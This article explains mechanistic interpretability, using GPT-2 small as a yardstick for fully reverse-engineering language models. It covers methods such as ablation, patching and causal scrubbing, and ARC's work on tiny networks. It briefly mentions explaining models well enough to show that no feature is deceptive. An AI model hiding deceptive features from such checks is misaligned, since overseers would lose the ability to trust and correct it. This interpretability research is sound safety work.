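# GPT-2 small as a yardstick for complete reverse engineering of language models

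## GPT-2 small and the argument built on it

GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters, which are numbers set during training. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. A user can generate continuous prose by repeatedly choosing one, adding it to the text and running the model again. The prose is poor by present standards. One sample on the model's download page, Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, continues the opening "Hello, I'm a language model," with "a language for thinking, a language for expressing thoughts".

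Researchers value the model because it is small enough to analyze piece by piece. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps one as explicit as pseudocode. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares the task to recovering a program's source code from its compiled binary. Anyone can inspect all 124 million numbers in GPT-2 small, but they were set by training rather than by a programmer, and none of them are labelled.

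Interpretability researchers have worked on GPT-2 small since about 2021, and nobody has explained it completely. The model has therefore become a yardstick. People argue that if years of work have not fully explained a model this small, then the leading models of 2026, which are thousands of times larger, cannot be explained. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of what the model contains and how people experiment on it.

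### One sentence through the model

*Building GPT-2 from Scratch*, a programming tutorial, gives the model the text "I live in France, and I speak" and gets back " French" as the most likely continuation. Getting from the input to this prediction takes five stages.

A fixed program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a vocabulary of 50,257. This text becomes eight tokens, including the comma. The model accepts up to 1,024 tokens at once.

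The model next embeds each token in the text. It has one table with a row of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and a second table with a row for every position. It adds the token's row to the row for its position. A token that occurs twice therefore uses the same token row both times but gets a different vector at each position.

The eight vectors for this text are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The model then passes the stream through 12 layers, none of which overwrites it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) write the stream leaving an attention step as x + y, where x is the stream entering the step and y is the sum of the attention heads' outputs.

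Each layer has two steps, attention and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its QK part compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each position up to and including it, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. Its OV part determines what the head copies from the positions with high weight. For example, at "speak", a head might put most of its weight on "France" and add to the stream a vector that identifies the country. The 12 heads in a layer work in parallel, and each compresses what it reads into 64 numbers.

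The MLP step processes each position separately, through 3,072 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream and passes the sum through a curve that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. It then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, in proportion to the result. The bend in the curve allows a neuron to respond to a combination, such as a verb of speaking together with information about France, and to output almost nothing when only one of the two is present.

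After the twelfth layer the model compares the final vector at "speak" with every row of the token table, which now serves in reverse. This gives 50,257 scores, called logits. The model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, and the results are the next-token probabilities, with " French" at the top. (A normalisation step, the layer norm, rescales the stream before each attention and MLP step and once more at the end.)

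The roles of the head and the neuron in this account are illustrations. The architecture allows them, but only experiments can show which heads and neurons produce " French" here. Researchers have done much of that work for one other kind of sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections said to produce it. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

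### Where the parameters are

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. The parameter counts follow from the same few dimensions, and the online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* gives the exact total.

| Part | Arithmetic | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
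| Attention | 12 layers × 2,362,368 | 28,348,416 |
| MLPs | 12 layers × 4,722,432 | 56,669,184 |
| Layer norms | 25 × 1,536 | 38,400 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

GPT-2 small has about 39 million parameters in its embeddings, 28 million in attention and 57 million in MLPs. Each attention head has about 197,000 parameters, and each MLP neuron has 1,537 (768 input weights, 768 output weights and one bias). The output layer adds no parameters because it reuses the token embeddings.

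Older papers often give GPT-2 small 117 million parameters, repeating an early miscount by OpenAI, and leaving out the embeddings gives about 85 million. Whether the embeddings are counted matters more than the miscount when comparing models of different sizes. In GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, word embeddings take up about 30% of the smallest model and less than 1% of the largest, according to *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters*. Nearly all the added parameters are in the heads and MLPs.

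### Terms for the experiments

Loss is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts. At each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average it over a text. The loss is 0.71 if the model gave that token a probability of 49%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

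Ablation means replacing the output of one part of a model with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what depended on it. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a guide to the TransformerLens interpretability library, zeroes out one head in the first layer of GPT-2 small. On one sentence from the abstract of the GPT-2 paper, this raises the loss from 3.999 to 5.453. The probability that the model gives to the right token, taken as a geometric mean, falls from about 1.8% to 0.4%. Because this tests one head on one sentence, it illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how much the head matters in general.

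The choice of replacement affects the result. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, and they pointed out that zero is an arbitrary value because later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. They preferred to substitute the head's average output over many similar sentences. If a head normally passes on a name, the average removes which name it was but keeps the information that there was one.

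Activation patching is more selective than ablation. An activation is any value the network computes on the way to its output, and patching replaces one activation with the value it had on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with its saved value. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, the activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Ablation would also disturb parts of the model that respond to English or to the general form of a statement about a place, but patching leaves these as they were because the two prompts do not differ in those respects.

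The demo notebook scores such a test by the gap between the logits for "John" and "Mary". Its two prompts differ in one name, and the gap is 4.276 on the first and −2.738 on the second. A patch into the second prompt scores 1 if it raises the gap to 4.276 and 0 if it leaves the gap unchanged.

The direction of patching also matters. Patching an activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not shows whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching the other way shows whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can supply the right answer alone, breaking one changes nothing, so a search for necessary parts misses both, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. If the model needs both heads, only the search for necessary parts finds them.

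Ablation and patching act on parts of the network, and those parts represent features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is a Bible verse", an example from Nanda's glossary. People in the field know this definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions and wrote with one of them in mind: a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They also treat features as directions in the space of activations. In the classic illustration, from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

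Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons is not a list of features. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

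In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers on each of its two neighbours at about 31% of its strength. The network can tolerate this interference, or filter some of it out, as long as few features are active at once. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions in its residual stream and 3,072 neurons in each MLP, so it has room for a great many features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far the toy result carries over to real language models.

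### Why researchers settled on this model

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters but withheld it for fear of misuse, and instead released GPT-2 small, a much smaller version, for researchers to experiment with. The larger versions followed during the year, but the small one remained the most convenient. Its weights are free to download, and Hugging Face recently counted about 10 million downloads in a month. It needs roughly a gigabyte of memory and runs even without a graphics processor, according to *Model Selection Guide*, a tutorial chapter that also calls the GPT-2 family the most studied in interpretability. These low compute needs matter because interpretability experiments can require many runs of the model. A patching sweep over every layer and token position of one short sentence takes about 200.

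Shared tools then made it harder to move away from GPT-2 small. After leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, Nanda wrote TransformerLens out of frustration with the available open-source software. The library lets a user read or overwrite any activation while the model runs. It supports more than 40 models, and its demonstration uses GPT-2 small. The *GPT2-Small* page on Neuronpedia, a site for browsing model internals, lists six public releases of sparse autoencoders for the model between December 2023 and July 2024. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.) Researchers can therefore test a new method on GPT-2 small and compare the results with earlier ones. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-2 small, alongside five models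 of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random training seed.

GPT-2 small has drawbacks as a research subject. OpenAI published no snapshots from its training, its architecture is dated and its factual knowledge is thin. Researchers therefore also study other small models. The Pythia models share one architecture across many sizes and come with snapshots from throughout training. The TinyStories models, which are even smaller, are trained on simple synthetic children's stories and produce coherent text within that narrow domain. Some groups train small transformers specifically to reverse-engineer them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of the weights in theirs to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

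### The yardstick argument

People usually make the argument from GPT-2 small in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises.

1. Skilled researchers have spent much effort on explaining GPT-2 small.
2. They have explained only a small share of the model.
3. The work of explaining a model completely grows with the model's size.
4. Methods, and the pace of work with them, will stay roughly as they have been.

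Conclusion: complete reverse engineering of frontier models, the most capable language models of their time, is out of reach.

The first two premises together give a rate, the share of the model explained per unit of effort. The third uses that rate to estimate the effort a larger model would need, and the fourth rules out a reduction in that estimate. In the simplest version, work grows in proportion to parameters, so the larger model would need k × E / s, where E is the effort so far, s is the share of GPT-2 small explained, and k is the ratio of the two models' sizes. A model with a trillion parameters is about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2 small. If s were one twentieth, a value chosen only for illustration, that model would need 160,000 times all the effort so far.

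The conclusion is about what people could feasibly do, not whether an explanation of frontier models exists. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* comes close to this conclusion on general grounds of size and complexity. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends trying for full understanding, starting with small models. The four premises need different kinds of evidence, so the following sections examine them one at a time, beginning with what a person would have to show before calling a model explained.

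## What counts as a complete explanation

A complete explanation of GPT-2 small would account for everything the model computes, on all its inputs, in terms a person can follow and check. Useful explanations fall between the bare parameters, which determine every output but which nobody can follow, and "it predicts the next token", which is easy to follow but leaves out almost everything. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network. The share of GPT-2 small that researchers have explained (s in the yardstick argument) therefore depends on how much simplification one accepts and how one tests for faithfulness.

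### Senses of "explained"

In the weakest sense, explaining a part of a model means labelling when it is active, as in "this neuron responds to French text". That example appears in Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written debate between Neel Nanda and two sceptics, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris objected that such a neuron might do something nobody understands, but only in French. Greenblatt added that if a model has many such neurons, they cannot all do the same job, so the label must miss most of what makes each one useful.

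A feature's label can also fit the data without describing a concept the network uses. In a comment on the debate, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals using fifty variables, such as furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activations might find a "giraffe" feature that is active exactly when the network draws a giraffe. But the part of the network that does the drawing would use only the fifty variables, not the concept of a giraffe.

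A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that is claimed to be sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers can find the right subset without knowing what any of its parts do. Nanda and Shlegeris agreed that the subset alone is not an explanation, and that someone must still assign meanings to its parts, connections and intermediate values.

Anyone who knows what a part of a network does should be able to write a program that does the same thing and can replace that part. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a set of axioms. The analyst divides the network into steps and writes a program with the same number of steps, along with rules for translating activations into the program's symbols and back. On all but a small fraction of inputs, each step of the program must give the same result as the network's step,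 and substituting it must leave the network's final output unchanged. The same must hold when the program runs several steps in a row, because small errors can compound. If GPT-2 small's 12 layers each had a program that was right on 99% of inputs, and the errors were independent, the 12 programs together would get every step right on about 89% of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues consider a program's intelligibility subjective and leave open how to judge it.

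Bushnaq has instead asked for a sketch of Python code that a person could write by hand, without training anything, and that could talk. Bushnaq compares this to a 17th-century scholar looking at a modern car, who needs the idea of a combustion engine before a list of every plate and cable. The program would not have to agree with GPT-2 small on any particular sentence. A giant lookup table could replace a layer perfectly without explaining how language models talk. There may be no short program of the kind Bushnaq wants, if the ability to talk is spread over a vast number of special cases.

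In the most demanding sense, a complete explanation accounts for why the whole model achieves its loss, including every rule and exception that improves its predictions. No one person could hold all of it in mind. Surprise accounting, one way to score such explanations, also penalizes their length. A weaker standard is that a person could answer any particular question about the model given enough time. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that this standard is hardly easier to meet, because to be sure of one answer, the person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might overturn it.

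### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues defined tests for the circuit they found in GPT-2 small that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". F is the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. F(M) is the gap for the whole model, and F(C) is the gap after ablating everything outside the circuit C.

A circuit C is faithful if it performs a task about as well as the whole model M, meaning that |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F measures performance on the task. The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit alone scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

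If either of two mechanisms can produce the behaviour alone, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful even though it omits the other. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, meaning that for every set of parts K inside the circuit, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small, where "\ K" means "with K ablated". In other words, the circuit and the model should perform about equally well after the same parts are ablated from both. In the example, ablating the known mechanism ruins the circuit's performance but not the model's, which reveals the omission.

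A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets, and subsets of heads with the same role, gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, a search that chose heads one at a time to make the difference as large as possible. The search found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original gap. A cruder circuit that left out several groups of heads came within 0.1 of the model on faithfulness, closer than the full circuit did, but was easier to prove incomplete. A high faithfulness score alone is therefore poor evidence that a circuit is complete.

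Minimality requires that the circuit include no unnecessary parts. For each part v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other parts for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large, meaning that removing v makes a difference once K is gone. Every head in the circuit passed, though some changed the gap by only about 1% of its original size. Other circuits have more unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* statistically tests six published circuits, and removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they matched the model.

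The choice of replacement affects these scores too. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over sentences with the same template, whereas Leo Gao's group at OpenAI later averaged them over the entire training distribution. The second test is harder because the replacements no longer preserve information about the sentence's grammar.

### Causal scrubbing

Ordinary ablation is suited to testing claims about which parts of a model matter. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that it is less suited to testing claims about what information each part carries. Their method, causal scrubbing, tests both kinds of claim at once by making every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

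Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) illustrates this with a small network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the two answers with an "or", and part C is irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, then on the input (5, 6, 7) the experimenter can replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, which excludes (8, 0, 4). C's can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all such replacements together, choosing each input at random from those permitted.

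The result is an average score for the scrubbed model, E_scrubbed(h, D), where h is the hypothesis and D the dataset. The experimenter compares it with the original model's average, E[f(x)], where f is usually the loss. If the two are close, the replacements removed nothing important to the score.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, two partial hypotheses scored 88% and 84%, and a more specific one that combined them scored 72%. Redwood also tested explanations of induction, which is predicting B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the standard account of induction scored 35%. A revised account that allowed information to flow along several more paths scored 86%.

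In causal scrubbing, more specific hypotheses tend to score lower because they allow more replacements. A hypothesis that everything matters allows none, so it scores 100% but explains nothing. The score should therefore be read together with how detailed the hypothesis is. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, and it can overrate a hypothesis that omits parts whose role is to suppress another part.

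A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote in a comment that they no longer knew how to interpret such percentages. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the actual scores were too low to show whether the explanations were useful. Shlegeris, reviewing the work in January 2024, still thought these percentages were the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained. The Redwood team had stopped working on interpretability because of the low scores.

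### Loss recovered

Loss recovered is simpler and more common:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the explanation) / (ablated loss − intact loss)

Setting the output of the first-layer head discussed earlier to zero raised GPT-2 small's loss on one sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. If a program written to imitate the head gave a loss of 4.29 in its place, it would recover (5.453 − 4.29) / (5.453 − 3.999), or 80%, of that increase. But if replacing the head's output with its average, rather than zero, raised the loss only to 4.5, the same program would recover 42% measured from that baseline, so a recovery percentage is hard to interpret unless the baseline is given.

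The measure also allows a stricter test of labels. A person or a language model reads only the label and a text, and estimates how active the feature should be at each token. The experimenter replaces the real activations in the model under study with these estimates and measures the loss. A vague label such as "French text" may predict roughly when a feature is active but not how strongly, and any resulting damage to the model's predictions raises the loss.

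Gao recommends both this test and causal scrubbing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, but considers both imperfect. Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so the field has to measure progress with weaker ones. The post does not list those metrics. Gao considers the zeros good for research because they leave plenty of room for measurable improvement. But they are a problem for the yardstick argument, because if s is zero, the estimated effort k × E / s is infinite for a model of any size, including GPT-2 small. The argument therefore needs a test that existing work can at least partly pass.

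### Why high percentages flatter

In the 2023 debate, Shlegeris pointed out that GPT-2 small already achieves most of the fall in loss between an ablated model and GPT-4. Most of that fall comes from basic spelling, grammar and word frequency, which small models also learn. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ablated model has a loss of 10, GPT-2 small a loss of 3 and a frontier model a loss of 2. An explanation that reduced the frontier model to the level of GPT-2 small would recover (10 − 3) / (10 − 2), or 87.5%, of the loss difference, while omitting everything the frontier model can do that GPT-2 small cannot.

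Greenblatt derived a threshold of about 99% from this. By a rough estimate, if an explanation captures less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, the explained part performs no better than GPT-3.5. If a new model's dangerous abilities are ones its predecessor lacked, a 90% explanation might miss all of them, and no one could tell from the percentage. Greenblatt called the figures ballpark estimates, and Shlegeris thought the standard might have to be several nines (99.9% or higher).

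Nanda suggested measuring the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 instead. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the same quantity. In the invented example, 87.5% on the old scale becomes 0% on the new one, and 95% becomes 60%. The new scale is easier to read, but someone still has to decide how high a score is enough.

Nanda found the 98% figure compelling but doubted that interpretability needs anything close to 99%. One reason was that replacing one part of the model can disrupt the layer norm, or another part that normally cancels some of the replaced part's output. Some of the missing performance may therefore come from the experiment's method rather than a wrong explanation. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume so, since a wrong explanation would produce the same shortfall. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which could help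 separate the two causes.

Nanda's other reason was that GPT-4 probably gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being 1% better everywhere, and researchers could study those things directly. This is a good reason to test explanations on particular tasks, and Greenblatt accepted part of it. If GPT-3.5 did half as well as GPT-4 on some task, an explanation that preserved 80% of GPT-4's performance would have to contain something GPT-3.5 lacks. Greenblatt expected finding such an explanation to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text.

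The reply does not justify relying on high percentages on general text, because a 95% explanation could include those crucial abilities or miss all of them. Nanda also conceded that the ambitious goal of listing all of a model's features to show that none is deceptive would need something like a 99.9% explanation. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed Nanda for a podcast, Nanda no longer hoped for full reverse engineering and saw interpretability as one useful safety tool among many.

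People disagree about whether 99% is attainable. Rohin Shah, commenting on the debate, observed that circuits reach it only by including a large fraction of the model, and guessed that the models really are that messy. The commenter johnswentworth attributed the large circuits to primitive methods.

### Scoring by training compute

Greenblatt instead asks how much compute it would take to train a model as good as the explanation. The experimenter puts the explanation into the model, measures the loss, and uses a scaling curve to find how much training compute normally achieves that loss. The score is that compute as a fraction of the compute used to train the original model.

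The table compares the two scores for an imaginary model with a loss of 3 and an ablated loss of 10, assuming that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10%.

| Loss recovered | Loss with the explanation | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.40 | 0.02% |
| 90% | 3.70 | 1% |
| 95% | 3.35 | 9% |
| 99% | 3.07 | 60% |
| 99.9% | 3.007 | 95% |

The last few percent of the loss take by far the most compute to achieve in training, and the compute score weights them accordingly. The score also shows why percentages from models of different sizes are hard to compare. On the same assumptions, recovering 95% in a larger model with a loss of 2 corresponds to only about 2% of its training compute, compared with 9% for the smaller model. Greenblatt suggested aiming to explain the parts of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, well enough that the explanations together perform as well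 as GPT-2 small.

The compute score measures how well an explanation predicts text, not whether anyone understands it. Replacing GPT-2 medium with GPT-2 small would meet Greenblatt's target exactly without explaining anything, so the score is useful only for explanations that people can already follow. Equal loss also doesn't imply equal abilities, because a large model damaged by a poorly fitting replacement may not behave like a small model with the same loss.

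The choice of score changes the yardstick estimate. An explanation of the imaginary model that recovered 95% of the loss would give an s of 0.95 by one measure and 0.09 by the other. Using 0.09 instead of 0.95 makes the estimated effort for a frontier model about ten times as large, even though the work done is the same.

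## Models small enough to explain completely

If any network can be explained completely, the easiest should be a tiny one trained on a single task that people already know how to do. Studying such networks shows whether GPT-2 small is hard to explain only because of its size.

### Adding on a clock

The best-known success is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and about 227,000 parameters. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised the training pairs and generalised to the rest only after about 10,000 passes through them. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

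The trained model treats each number as a position on a clock face with 113 hours. Its embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The attention and MLP steps then combine the two inputs with school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A matching identity gives the sine. The output layer scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. On a single clock, the runner-up would score 99.8% as high as the right answer, which is too close for confident predictions. The model therefore adds up the scores from five clocks, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one on one clock scores much lower on others.

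Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing neurons with single-frequency formulas. The formulas fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those 433 raised the loss by 3% without affecting accuracy. The account also predicts that the output layer uses only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each clock. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, but they can affect the output only through the same ten directions.

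*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the addition algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which is true of particular trained networks rather than of the task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), networks trained with other settings can learn a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", or run several in parallel. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that no one fully knows why training produces clocks, though explaining what a finished network computes doesn't require knowing this.

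Modular multiplication looked much messier. When researchers analysed a trained network with the same clocks, it seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, and they suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes the mess to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³, or 3⁵. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to be adding exponents. Some of what looks inexplicable in larger models may also become explicable in the right coordinates, though nobody can tell in advance how much.

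### Proofs as a test of understanding

Someone who understands a network should be able to prove things about it without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, then copies whatever it attends to. The models average 99.92% accuracy.

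The longest proof runs a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. A second proof treats where the head looks separately from what it copies, so it needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees 95% accuracy. A third proof uses the whole explanation. It takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70% accuracy.

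The guarantee shrinks because a proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues replaced several of the head's matrices with simple approximations, each error was small, but they could not rule out the errors reinforcing one another. The proof had to allow for that worst case, which was so bad that the proof guaranteed nothing. They also found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and that among proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

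The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Proving that one neuron drives another requires ruling out a third neuron that cancels the effect. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that no such neuron exists until someone points one out. ARC calls the result a heuristic explanation. On the same largest-number task, one heuristic explanation gave an estimate much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs did.

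### What ARC counts as an explanation

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny networks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large ones completely. The set includes transformers and recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time), with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest model that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest on which it spent substantial effort has 432, and ARC failed to explain it fully.

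ARC defines an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of how well the model performs, deduced from its weights instead of measured by running it on examples. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, so a hundred correct answers prove nothing about the model's average performance.

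An estimate can be mechanistic and still be useless. If a model chooses among ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, but it can be made without looking at the model's weights. ARC grades estimates in two ways.

The first compares error with compute. Running a model on random inputs also gives an estimate of its accuracy, and more runs make the estimate more precise. For a model that is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 runs give a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. A good mechanistic estimate should have no more error than sampling that uses the same amount of compute. One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many copies of the model with noise added to the weights.

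The second, surprise accounting, asks how surprising the model's performance remains once someone has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term measures, in bits, how much the explanation leaves to chance. ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, which is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit, but an OR gate outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs, so the total falls to about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two must always be TRUE. Checking this takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise.

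ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. By this measure, a lookup table adequately explains memorised facts if no other explanation has less surprise.

### Ten parameters, step by step

ARC worked longest on recurrent networks that report the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest of these networks has two hidden neurons and ten parameters. It reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to report the position of the smaller one.

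The idea is easiest to see in a version that ARC wrote by hand. The first neuron adds each new number and the second subtracts it. Each neuron also subtracts its own previous value and adds the other's, and any negative result becomes zero. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second number, the first neuron holds 5 − 3 = 2, and the second holds 0 because 3 − 5 is negative. A positive value in the first neuron favours the first position, which is correct because 3 is smaller. This version is right on every pair of unequal numbers.

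The trained weights follow the same pattern of signs, but their sizes differ, so ARC had to work out how often the model fails.

1. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The network has no constant terms, so if every pair (x₀, x₁) is a point on a plane, the plane divides into wedges that meet at the origin, and Δ is linear within each wedge.
2. The signs and rough sizes of the weights imply that in every wedge Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ both positive. The model is right if Δ is negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger.
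3. There are six wedges. In four of them, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the model is always right.
4. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer switches. There a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the model switches its answer along a line tilted very slightly from the correct one.
5. ARC tests the model on numbers from a standard normal distribution, for which every direction from the origin is equally likely. The error rate is therefore the share of a full circle that lies between the two lines, 1 / (2π × 2¹¹), or about 1 in 13,000.

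The measured error rate is very close to this. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well as this handful of operations. The surprise comes from the checks:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients, in two wedges | 22 |
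| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation behind the model, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But the number of wedges grows exponentially as the network processes more steps, so checking them one by one would eventually take more bits than the weights contain.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter model has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the model's weights to treat many cases as one, and the resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding, but it used the analysis to write an improved version of the model by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

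The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Case-by-case checking is no longer practical, so ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep a running maximum. At each step neuron 4 takes the new number and subtracts the largest so far, which leaves zero unless the new number sets a record. One step later, neuron 2 adds that amount to its own value. (The running maximum starts at zero, so negative numbers never raise it.)

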